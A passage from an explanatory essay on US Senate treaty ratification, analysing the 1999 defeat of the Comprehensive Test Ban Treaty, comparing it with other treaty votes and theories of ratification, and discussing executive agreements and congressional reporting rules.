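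Forty-four senators were already committed against the treaty, and 11 of them would have had to change their minds in less than two weeks for it to pass. Committees heard witnesses on only three days, from 5 to 7 October. The White House publicised endorsements from 32 Nobel prize-winners in physics, and Kyl produced a letter from six former defense secretaries who opposed ratification. When Cohen spoke in favour of the treaty, Helms read out arguments Cohen had made against a test ban as a senator.

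Richard Lugar of Indiana, the Republican Clinton relied on most often in foreign policy, announced on 7 October that he would vote no. Another Republican, Slade Gorton, called this "fatal". By the end of 8 October, John Warner, Pete Domenici and Chuck Hagel had also declared against the treaty. The laboratory directors' reassuring letter was dated 8 October, too late to influence Lugar and probably the others.

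### Why 62 senators could not postpone the vote

Daschle and Lott were discussing a delay by 5 October. Lott wanted Clinton to request one and promise not to bring the treaty back during Clinton's presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the White House thought events abroad might yet make ratification urgent.

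On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter from Warner and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, that favoured waiting until the next Congress. At least 17 of them were not Democrats. Daschle promised not to seek a vote before 2001 "absent unforeseen changes in the international situation". Lott tentatively accepted similar wording, but Gorton thought the exception absurd.

Kyl then circulated a legal argument from Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official. Feith argued that because Clinton had signed the treaty, the United States would have to keep observing the test ban if the Senate merely postponed the vote. The White House reasoned similarly, since a promise to shelve the treaty might have weakened the legal case for observing it.

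Changing the 1 October agreement required unanimous consent again. That evening Kyl, Coverdell and Helms told Lott they would not support Daschle's deal, and James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would block any delay. Most accounts blame this small group for the vote going ahead.

Inhofe could stop a negotiated delay, but a simple majority could also have postponed the vote. Lott had interrupted the debate to deal with a spending bill, and on 13 October he needed to win a motion to return to the treaty. The Congressional Record (1999) shows that he won by 55 to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. If five Republicans had switched sides, the tie would have defeated the motion. But those who had signed the letter the day before all voted for it, as did Specter, Jeffords, John Chafee and Gordon Smith, the four Republicans who voted for the treaty itself a few hours later.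 Party loyalty therefore prevented a delay by majority vote.

In the final vote, 44 Democrats and those four Republicans supported a resolution that included Clinton's six safeguards. Fifty Republicans voted against it, along with Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had left the party to become an independent. Byrd, who had complained that afternoon about how little time the Senate had spent on the treaty, voted "present".

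### Weighing the explanations

Lott said that the vote was about the substance of the treaty and nothing else. The best evidence for this is that Lugar, Warner, Domenici and Ted Stevens of Alaska all voted no, though they had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. They were plainly not opposed to arms control in general. Owens adds two arguments on the merits to those about detection and reliability:

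- *Proliferation.* A country can build a simple bomb without testing it, and American restraint since 1992 had not stopped China, India or Pakistan from testing. Supporters could reply that the treaty would still make it hard to develop the more advanced weapons that fit on missiles.
- *Permanence.* Nobody could know what weapons the country would need decades later. Owens compares the test ban to the ABM Treaty, which still limited missile defences 27 years after the Senate had approved it.

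Many of the same senators wanted the United States to keep refraining from nuclear tests, according to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a State Department summary of their statements. Warner saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing. Supporting a moratorium while opposing the treaty was consistent, because a president can end a moratorium at any time, while leaving the treaty would have required publicly invoking the country's supreme interests.

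44 senators had made up their minds before any committee heard a witness, mostly after briefings from one side. Lugar himself said many senators knew little about the treaty. Their doubts may have been sincere and even correct, but hardly anyone had tested them.

The roll calls are the strongest evidence that the Senate rejected the treaty for partisan reasons. At a press conference the day after the vote, published as the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, the arms control lobbyist John Isaacs called the debate "three parts politics for every one part substance". He thought Republicans despised Clinton so much after the Lewinsky scandal that they would hurt the country to hurt him. But Isaacs had just lost a long campaign for the treaty, and he could not know the motives of the 51 senators who voted against it. Kyl denied that anyone had voted to embarrass the president.

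The evidence for an electoral motive is better, because some of it comes from the treaty's opponents. Kyl and Coverdell found that 16 of the 17 Republicans facing re-election in 2000 would be happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999 so that it did not come up in their campaigns. They had reason to worry. In a June poll reported by Kimball, 82 per cent of Americans and 80 per cent of Republicans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Bob Smith argued on the Senate floor that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

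Writers on both sides agree that the White House prepared badly. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to win the Senate's approval for NATO's expansion in 1998, but appointed none for the test ban. He was also occupied with his impeachment and then the war in Kosovo. Clinton called Lott to ask for a delay only about two hours before the vote, while Cohen and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright were at an event in Maine. Coverdell said that a call a week earlier might have produced a deal to postpone the vote.

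A better campaign would have had to start much sooner to win the vote. Even with all 45 Democrats, Clinton needed 22 of the other 55 senators. About 30 of those were already opposed by June, so he would have had to win over nearly all the rest. Thomas Graham, a former arms control negotiator, thought several months of hearings might have made approval possible. Isaacs agreed, but conceded that nothing would have worked if Republicans were determined to unite against the treaty.

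Lott's control of the schedule made it harder to win anyone over. In earlier debates, senators and the administration had used the months of hearings to negotiate conditions. On the day of the vote, Lott defended the schedule by saying that the CTBT would get 15 or 16 hours on the floor, more than most treaties. Daschle answered that the Senate had held 23 days of hearings on a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and 19 on START I. Daschle had the stronger argument, because floor speeches could not replace hearings, where senators could question witnesses.

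The schedule explains why the Senate rejected the treaty instead of leaving it unapproved, but not why 51 senators voted against it. Without the agreement of 1 October, the treaty would most likely have stayed in Helms's committee. The Democrats share responsibility for that agreement, because they demanded a vote without knowing the count and accepted Lott's terms when they could have refused. Once 44 senators had committed to opposing the treaty, a slower timetable might have avoided a formal rejection, but it probably would not have produced 67 votes in favor. So many senators were opposed partly because of real doubts about the treaty, partly because of party interest, and in large part because Kyl had started work months before Clinton did.

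### After the vote

Within hours of the vote, Clinton announced that the United States would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Albright wrote to other governments that the country would also keep to its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms replied that the Senate's vote had ended any such obligations.

After the vote, Hagel, who had voted no, and Joseph Lieberman, who had voted yes, said they would work together on changes that could win the treaty enough support. Warner proposed a bipartisan commission, led by Schlesinger, to find a test ban that the Senate would accept.

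Some critics suggested a treaty that lasted ten years or allowed very small tests, but other governments were unlikely to agree. Graham said an exception for small tests could not be negotiated. When American negotiators had earlier sought a special right to leave after ten years, countries without nuclear weapons answered that they would then also limit their promise not to acquire such weapons to ten years.

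The Senate has not voted on the CTBT again. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures but lacked ratification from nine countries that must ratify it for it to take effect, including the United States and China. Russia had ratified it but later withdrew its ratification.

### The dispute over testing since October 2025

In October 2025 President Trump directed the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify it. Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department runs warhead tests, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump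 accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and that Russia also threatened to resume tests.

Early in 2026 the administration accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and from other seismic stations are inconclusive. The two sides had argued about this kind of case in 1999. Owens had warned that monitors would not be able to identify such an event. Supporters can answer that if the treaty were in force, its members could ask for an inspection of the site.

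The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge. Kimball, who now heads the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but he believed the White House was still exploring how to do it.

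The administration has since been working on ways to detect muffled nuclear tests and gain access to China's nuclear sites. On 1 October, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States had conducted an experiment with conventional explosives to help it recognise muffled tests like those it suspects China of conducting. Five days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

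On 19 November Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

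## What separates the treaties that passed from those that failed?

The Senate voted on test ban treaties in 1963 and 1999. Both times, polls showed most Americans in favour, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified for the treaty, and a Democratic president offered safeguards to senators with doubts. Yet the 1963 treaty won 80 votes and the 1999 treaty won 48. Those three advantages were evidently not enough, so it helps to start with what a president needs to win consent.

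### Bargaining abroad and at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a *two-level game*. At one level, governments negotiate a text with each other. At the other, each negotiator needs approval at home, which may mean a vote in the legislature or the cooperation of ministries, unions or generals. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's *win-set*. Governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so a negotiator who needs more votes at home has fewer possible deals.

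The two-thirds rule shrinks the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. This can help American negotiators get better terms. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set does not always bring better terms, as Clinton found at Kyoto after the 95–0 vote. It also makes other governments wary, because a president may sign in good faith and then fail to get the treaty ratified, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*.

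A senator voting on a treaty has to compare it with no treaty, because any change to the terms counts as a rejection unless the other governments accept it. No treaty often means the status quo, but sometimes things would get worse without an agreement. Putnam argues that the less people stand to lose from having no agreement, the fewer agreements they will approve.

### The pivotal senator's choice

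These ideas give a simple condition for consent. Let T be the value of the treaty to the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds, S the value of any safeguards or other concessions that come with it, and N the value of having no treaty. The Senate consents if

T + S > N.

This is nearly true by definition, because nobody can observe the three values directly and people are tempted to infer them from the result. It becomes useful when someone asks senators beforehand how they will vote, as Kyl did in 1999. It also shows that a president gains no Senate votes by making strong supporters more enthusiastic.

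To see what a concession does, suppose the Senate has four groups, and each senator has a score for how much better or worse off they think the country would be with the treaty than without it. As a concession, the president can add a weapons programme that sceptics like and supporters dislike.

| Group | Senators | Treaty alone | With a modest programme | With a large programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
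| Strong supporters | 40 | +10 | +8 | +6 |
| Mild supporters | 18 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Doubters | 12 | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| Opponents | 30 | −8 | −5 | −2 |
| Votes in favour | | 58 | 70 | 52 |

The treaty alone gets 58 of the 67 votes it needs, so it fails without support from some doubters. The modest programme wins over the 12 doubters, and the treaty passes by 70 to 30. But this makes the treaty worth a fifth less to the strong supporters and to a president who shares their views. The large programme pleases the doubters more but defeats the treaty, because 18 mild supporters no longer think the deal is worthwhile. If the treaty needed only a simple majority, the president would not have to concede anything.

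Putnam judges a side payment by how much it improves the chance of ratification, so a concession to a senator who would have voted yes anyway is wasted. President Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to win votes for the Panama Canal Treaty.

In practice, presidents do not know the numbers in the table. Putnam notes that if negotiators knew every win-set exactly, they would never submit an agreement that was going to lose. A floor defeat therefore usually means that somebody miscounted the votes, as the Democrats did in 1999.

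### Seven explanations and four votes

The condition does not explain why the pivotal senator favors or opposes a treaty. The table compares seven common explanations with the four votes. In the 1997 column, a yes vote supported conditions on a climate treaty, so anything that made senators doubt such a treaty would have raised the number of yes votes.

| | 1963 test ban (80–19) | 1988 Montreal Protocol (83–0) | 1997 Kyoto conditions (95–0) | 1999 test ban (48–51) |
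|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Strong: fallout in milk | Partial: ozone hole over Antarctica | Weak: mostly forecasts | Weak: tests were underground |
| Cost to domestic industry | Low | Moderate, but regulation was likely anyway | High, though disputed | Low |
| Obligations on rivals | Same for the Soviet Union; France and China stayed out | Ten-year delay for developing countries | No new limits for China or India | Same for every member |
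| Ease of verification | High | Not a main issue | Not a main issue | Disputed for small tests |
| Support of expert agencies | Joint Chiefs in favour, weapons laboratories divided | In favour by the time of signing | No finished treaty to judge | Joint Chiefs in favour, laboratory directors in favour with conditions |
| President's party | Democratic | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |
| Control of the schedule | Supporters | Supporters | The resolution's supporters | Opponents |

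The 1963 vote shows that a Democratic president can win consent to arms control, although Kennedy's party had an unusually large Senate majority. It also shows that a treaty can pass without binding every rival, since France and China refused to sign.

Visible harm does not seem to decide whether a treaty passes. The Montreal Protocol drew no opposing votes, while 19 senators opposed the 1963 test ban treaty, even though fallout was a more visible harm than ozone loss. Senators accepted real costs to an American industry under the Protocol. It also gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, so senators do not always insist on equal obligations.

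The 1997 vote is consistent with most explanations of why treaties pass or fail, but not with party, because senators of both parties voted the same way. High costs and the lack of obligations for rivals were both present, so the vote count cannot show which mattered more.

The Senate's 1999 defeat of the CTBT rules out more explanations than any of the other votes. The treaty threatened no major industry, bound Russia and China on the same terms as the United States, and had the support of the Joint Chiefs. Three explanations remain: doubts about verification, a Democratic president who needed Republican votes, and opponents' control of the schedule. All three made defeat more likely, so this vote does not show which of them mattered. Other cases are needed to separate the explanations, because there are seven of them and only four votes, one of which was not on a treaty.

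### The treaty that failed in 1996 and passed in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, is the closest comparison to the CTBT. Both treaties came before a Republican Senate during Clinton's presidency, with Jesse Helms chairing the Foreign Relations Committee and Trent Lott as majority leader. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) pairs them for this reason. Most of the public supported both treaties, so public opinion cannot explain why the Senate treated them differently.

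The convention nearly failed too. In 1996 the administration expected ratification to be easy and put little effort into it, while a small conservative group, the Center for Security Policy, told senators in briefings that the treaty was unverifiable and expensive. Then Robert Dole, the Republican candidate for president and a former supporter of the treaty, wrote to Lott expressing reservations. Moderate Republicans became less willing to support it, and in September the administration asked the Senate to withdraw the treaty just before a scheduled vote.

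After the election Clinton tried again, this time leading the campaign himself, starting with his annual address to Congress. Supporters commissioned a poll, which found that even conservative voters favoured the ban, and some Republican senators began to worry that their party would be seen as favouring poison gas. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied undecided senators, and Richard Lugar quietly tried to persuade his Republican colleagues. Helms demanded major concessions for releasing the treaty, including a reorganisation of the State Department and reform of the United Nations, and the administration made a separate deal with him. Lott and Dole came to support the treaty, and on 24 April 1997 the Senate consented by 74 to 26.

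The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes in a Senate with 45 Democrats, so at least 29 Republicans must have voted for it. Two and a half years later, only four Republicans voted for the CTBT. The convention had also faced a hostile committee chair and doubts about verification, and it too came up under a Democratic president and a Republican majority leader. Those conditions were therefore not enough to defeat an arms control treaty.

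Bower concludes that the main difference was presidential leadership. Clinton campaigned hard for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but did little for the CTBT, which also had no industry lobby behind it. The best evidence is the change in the convention's fortunes between 1996 and 1997, when the text, the president and the committee chair stayed the same. But other things changed besides the campaign. The presidential election was over, and the convention was about to take effect without the United States, which gave Clinton a reason to hurry and senators a deadline.

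Leadership explains less of the difference in outcome between the two treaties, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was easier to support. The Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated it. The armed forces saw no need for chemical weapons, and American law already required the government to destroy its stockpile. Chemical companies expected heavy economic penalties if the United States stayed out. The country would have given up its chemical weapons even without the convention, but other countries would have remained free to keep theirs. Senators had been in a similar position over the Montreal Protocol.

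Senators could see much less to lose in rejecting the test ban in 1999 than in rejecting the chemical weapons treaty. A senator who liked the moratorium on testing but distrusted a permanent ban could be fairly comfortable with no treaty. This is an inference from what senators said, and the roll call can't prove it, but it explains why Lugar and other Republicans voted for the chemical weapons treaty and against the test ban.

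### Three more votes

In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon had signed with the Soviet Union in 1974. The treaty limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Senators therefore had no general objection to limits on testing nine years before they rejected the CTBT. The 1974 treaty let the weapons laboratories keep testing below the limit, an ability many senators later wanted to protect, and tests near the limit were much easier to detect than the tiny ones at issue in 1999. But the president was a Republican in 1990 and a Democrat in 1999, so we cannot tell from this vote whether the treaty's terms or the president's party made the difference.

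The vote on New START separates the two somewhat better. Barack Obama signed this treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons in 2010, and the Senate approved it that December by 71 to 26, six more votes than it needed. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported it. A Democratic president could still win consent to arms control in a divided Senate, though he made large concessions to get it. Having no treaty also had a drawback, because inspections under an earlier agreement had lapsed in December 2009.

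In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the 66 it needed. According to *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, the committee's chairman, John Kerry, had expected it to pass quickly, and Dole, who supported it, had come to the chamber to see it succeed. The convention did not involve verifying weapons or restraining military rivals, and the United States already had its own disability rights law, passed in 1990. Existing law had helped the Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons treaty, but American companies stood to lose if the country stayed out of those agreements. No industry faced a comparable loss in 2012, so senators could vote no without much harm to anyone who might complain.

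### Why Democratic presidents pay more

After the CTBT's defeat John Isaacs, speaking at the Arms Control Association, repeated an old maxim of his trade, that Republican presidents find it much easier to get two-thirds for arms control. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, offer a reason and a formal model. They assume that everyone wants both security and money for other things, but in different proportions. If a country spends a share m of its resources on its armed forces and its adversary spends f, a politician's satisfaction is

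(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f).

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of whatever the two sides are competing for, and g measures how much the politician cares about that share. The value of g is high for hawks and low for doves.

If both countries spend a quarter of their resources on arms (m = f = 0.25), a president with g = 1 is content with that level and would cut spending only if the adversary did. A more dovish president, with g = 0.64, would want to cut to 0.15 even if the adversary cut nothing. When either president signs an arms control treaty, the president knows whether the adversary can be trusted to comply, but the pivotal senator does not. The senator can infer that the deal is safe if the more hawkish president signs it, but learns little from the dove's signature, because the dove might have signed even if the adversary couldn't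 be trusted.

A dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty. In the model this is an *endorser*, a senator who specialises in defence, knows what the president knows, and would never accept cuts if the adversary were going to cheat. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they ask for a concession in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Their endorsement is still credible after the president agrees to this. An endorser would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so other senators can learn something from the size of the concession. Kreps and colleagues call this added concession the *ratification premium*.

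They test the idea on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president:

- *SALT I and SALT II.* Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs new submarines and bombers in 1972, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter wanted to raise defence spending by 3 per cent in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whose judgement on defence others followed, asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 per cent. On 12 December Carter announced about 4 per cent. The invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the bargaining.
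- *The Moscow Treaty and New START.* George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia cut deployed warheads and had no inspection system of its own, but it passed without a single vote against. Obama's treaty had fairly similar limits and a new inspection system. He promised $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons when he sent it to the Senate, and raised this to about $85 billion over ten years after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections.

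Obama made these promises mainly to win over Jon Kyl, whom Republicans treated as their negotiator. Officials had at least 30 exchanges with him over 15 months, and he still withdrew his support. The administration kept its offer of money in place and won the endorsement of Bob Corker of Tennessee instead. A president can therefore make concessions to a senator and still not get the vote. Too large a concession can also drive supporters away, as in the example above. Three senators had warned Carter in 1979 not to build up weapons that SALT left unrestricted.

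The Moscow Treaty is also hard to reconcile with the view that senators insist on strong verification. John Kerry called its weak verification a "gaping hole" at the time, but the Senate voted 50 to 45 to reject his proposal to tighten the terms.

Kreps and colleagues make a good case that Democratic presidents gave larger concessions to win Senate votes, but two pairs of treaties cannot show that party was the reason. Russia had invaded Georgia between the two later treaties, and the parties had moved further apart. It is also doubtful that Carter came close to winning ratification. Five days after he announced higher military spending, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that the American military position was still weakening.

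Their list of 15 arms control treaties, signed either with Moscow or with many countries, gives only weak support to Isaacs's maxim. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved them all. Democrats signed six, and the Senate approved four, rejected one and never voted on the other. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 treaties, both would have landed on Democratic ones about one time in seven. The authors find no significant difference between the parties in the rate of ratification, and think the difference lies in what presidents must concede to win it.

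The model fits the two test bans reasonably well. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs got their safeguards, and Kreps and colleagues name Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, as a crucial Senate endorser. In 1999 Clinton could offer safeguards, but no Republican specialist would vouch for the treaty, since Lugar and Warner both opposed it.

In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such wish, and the president would have to offer more to either one. The roll call alone therefore cannot settle the long argument over whether Republicans defeated the CTBT for partisan reasons or because they had real doubts about it.

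### What slows treaties down

Most treaties are not arms control agreements, and few of them meet an organised campaign. In *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, Kelley and Pevehouse tracked, from 1967 onwards, 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 of these to the Senate, after an average wait of 1.8 years, and the Senate then took another two years on average. They used survival models, which estimate statistically how different conditions lengthen or shorten a wait.

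Kelley and Pevehouse's most surprising finding is that presidents sent treaties to the Senate more slowly when their party held more seats in Congress. A one-standard-deviation rise in the party's share of seats lengthened the wait by nearly 25 per cent. They explain that a president with a strong majority would rather use weeks of Senate time to pass domestic laws, which voters notice more than treaties. Lugar similarly said in 2009 that leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes on treaties because debate would crowd out matters with more domestic appeal.

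Once a treaty was in the Senate, three other conditions had clear effects:

- A more conservative chair of the Foreign Relations Committee lengthened the wait by nearly 40 per cent for each standard deviation.
- Treaties that needed implementing legislation took about 40 per cent longer.
- The Senate was about 40 per cent slower in years without a presidential election, when it had more chance of passing other laws.

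The share of seats held by the president's party had no clear effect of its own at this stage. The wait was far longer for human rights treaties than for environmental ones, but it did not differ reliably between arms control and environmental treaties.

These results support the idea that control of the schedule matters, and they fit what Helms did to both the chemical weapons treaty and the CTBT. But they measure delay, not votes. A treaty can wait for years because nobody thinks it is worth the Senate's time or because a third of the Senate would vote against it, and the length of the delay doesn't show which. On votes, Kelley and Pevehouse cite earlier studies that found conservative senators were more likely to oppose arms control treaties and the Panama Canal treaties, and to add reservations to treaties in general.

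### The treaties that never reach a vote

All of this evidence is incomplete because presidents choose which agreements to put before the Senate. Setear points out in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* that a president who asks for legislative approval risks delay, changes to the text and outright defeat. Presidents who foresee a defeat can withhold the treaty from the Senate, as Clinton did with Kyoto, or avoid making one. Researchers call this a *selection effect*, meaning that the cases people can observe differ systematically from those they cannot.

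In 2015 the political scientist Jeffrey Peake found that modern presidents make 95 per cent of their international agreements as executive agreements, according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). Many of those are routine and would have passed easily as treaties, so the figure does not measure how many agreements presidents were afraid to submit. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) found that in his first three years Obama used treaties far less often than earlier presidents, but executive agreements about as often. This suggests that he did without some treaties instead of replacing each one with an executive agreement.

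Kelley and Pevehouse tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each treaty was to reach the Senate and adding that estimate to their model of what happened there. It made no significant difference. But their data cover only signed treaties, so they leave out any treaty that a president decided not to negotiate because 34 senators would have opposed it.

Comparing only the treaties that reached a Senate vote probably understates how often cost to American industry stops a treaty. Neither the CTBT nor the disabilities convention, both rejected on the floor, would have cost industry much. When a treaty would be expensive, companies and unions object early and senators commit themselves against it, as they did five months before Kyoto, so the president has no reason to ask for a vote. The treaties that do lose on the floor are mostly those whose supporters misread the Senate, as Kerry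 did in 2012.

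## Can a president join or leave an agreement without the Senate?

Presidents join most international agreements without a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and in practice they can leave almost any agreement on their own. President Obama brought the United States into the 2015 Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate, and his successors left it, rejoined it and left it again. In February 2026 President Trump's administration gave notice that the United States would also leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Arms control is the main field where a statute requires presidents to get approval from the Senate or from both houses of Congress.

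### Where the authority comes from

An agreement that bypasses the Senate still needs a legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three: a statute, a treaty the Senate has already approved, and the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution.

Congress can authorise an agreement by statute before or after it is negotiated. Usually it authorises a whole class of agreements in advance and does not vote on the individual texts. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, for example, authorises large numbers of agreements on debt, defence and narcotics. Less often, the president negotiates a text and then asks both houses to pass a law approving it. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took this route in 1993, and the Senate passed the law by 61 to 38. The disabilities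 convention received the same Senate vote in 2012 but failed, because it was submitted as a treaty and needed a two-thirds majority.

A president's authority to make agreements under Article II alone is less certain. The Supreme Court has accepted that presidents can settle claims against foreign governments this way, partly because presidents decide which governments to recognise, but it has said little about how much further the power goes. The State Department often cites a power over the "conduct of foreign relations", which the Constitution does not mention. Since 2023 it has relied on Article II alone for agreements including a security agreement with Ukraine. If such an agreement conflicts with a federal statute, the statute prevails in American law.

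Authority from an earlier treaty is the least common of the three. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on who could try American soldiers there, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements.

In *Treaties' End* (2008), the law professor Oona Hathaway counted 375 treaties and 2,744 executive agreements between 1980 and 2000, excluding the executive agreements that presidents had most obviously made on their own authority. Nearly half of the treaties dealt with extradition, criminal assistance or taxation. A Senate committee study, cited in Chan Robles' *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, found that 88.3 per cent of executive agreements from 1946 to 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 per cent on treaties and 5.5 per cent on presidential authority alone.

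Congress was less involved than these figures suggest. Hathaway found fewer than ten laws from those two decades that approved a finished agreement, though she thinks she missed several. For most of the other agreements, Congress had given permission in general terms years earlier.

### Hathaway's case for a vote in both houses

Hathaway proposes that presidents stop using the treaty clause for nearly everything and submit finished agreements to both houses for a majority vote. She does not want Congress to authorise more agreements in advance. In a later article, *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009), she complained that existing practice had "left Congress with little power over international lawmaking". Her proposal would therefore take power from a minority of senators and from presidents who now act alone.

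She argues first that a majority vote in both houses is more democratic. The treaty clause excludes the House, and by her calculation senators representing about 8 per cent of the population can block a treaty. The two-thirds rule also gives the decision to senators far from the centre. She ranks the Senate of 2005–06 from left to right using a common measure of how senators vote, on which higher scores are more conservative. The 51st senator, Norm Coleman, scores 0.217, and the 67th, Chuck Hagel, scores 0.433.

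Her reform would make less difference than that comparison suggests, because a filibuster can raise the requirement for most laws to 60 votes. To overcome a filibuster, a president needs the 60th senator on her list, whose score of 0.343 is more than halfway from Coleman's to Hagel's. Congress can remove the filibuster for particular agreements, as it has done for trade, but senators must first agree to give it up.

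Her second argument is that a single law can both approve an agreement and put it into effect, so the president does not have to return to Congress for implementing legislation. In 1992 the Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, but the United States had still not joined when Hathaway wrote, because Congress had not passed the legislation to implement it.

She also thinks that agreements approved by both houses would last longer. A president can announce that the country is leaving one, but cannot repeal the law that Congress passed with it, so any part of that law that works without the agreement stays in force. But a law that only approves the agreement would have little effect after a withdrawal. The Justice Department concluded during Trump's first term that he could leave NAFTA on his own authority.

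The main constitutional objection is that the treaty clause would be nearly pointless if a president could always use an easier way to join agreements. John Yoo, a law professor who later advised the Justice Department, argues that Congress can approve only agreements on subjects it could legislate about. He thinks this rules out agreements on arms control, human rights, extradition and the environment. Hathaway accepts the principle but thinks Yoo defines Congress's powers far too narrowly, since Congress already legislates on many of these subjects. Laurence Tribe of Harvard adds that if agreements are ordinary legislation, Congress could pass one over a president's veto, which is hard to reconcile with the president's role in diplomacy. Hathaway answers that only a president can communicate the country's acceptance to other governments, so Congress could not join an agreement alone.

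No court has settled the argument. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide a challenge to NAFTA, holding that the question was political. The Justice Department takes a broad view of Congress's power, and one of its opinions concludes that Congress can authorise a president to make substantial changes to an existing treaty, "including an arms control treaty".

Others defend the two-thirds rule. Nixon (2026) argues in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that having to persuade a supermajority keeps American commitments "limited and meaningful". That is a reasonable case for a high threshold, but presidents have often responded to the threshold by avoiding Congress altogether.

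### What presidents must report

In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began to uncover agreements on military aid and bases that Congress had not known about. In 1972 Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send it the text of each executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. The act does not give Congress a vote on these agreements.

Presidents also make political commitments that are not legally binding, such as Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The original Case-Zablocki Act did not cover these. Since September 2023, an amended version has required the State Department to report monthly to Congress on binding agreements and important non-binding ones, explain the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days.

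The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the first audit of the new rules, *International Commitments* (2026). The State Department reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, and it reported 90 of them late. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials had concluded it. The department missed the publication deadline about half the time. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) reports that the department said it would carry out five of the GAO's seven recommendations.

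The department's explanations of legal authority are not much help either. For every non-binding instrument it has published, including one on the military use of AI, it gives the same general statement that the president represents the nation in foreign affairs.

Publication of international agreements appears to have worsened after Trump returned to office. In *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, Anderson (2026) says that the department posted nothing in the first months of 2025, resumed, and stopped again in July during large staff cuts. Anderson works for Lawfare, the legal publication that is suing the department, so this is one side's account. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the suit to proceed. But most of the late reports in the audit date from a period when Joe Biden was president for all but about the last two months, and Hollis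 describes delays going back decades.

Nixon mainly objects that even perfect reporting would come too late for Congress to influence an agreement. He would automatically block money for any agreement that Congress learns about late. Congress has tried something similar twice, but those bans ended once Congress had the text. The act also exempts non-binding instruments made under military or intelligence authority from reporting. In response to another lawsuit, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements.

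### The special rule for arms

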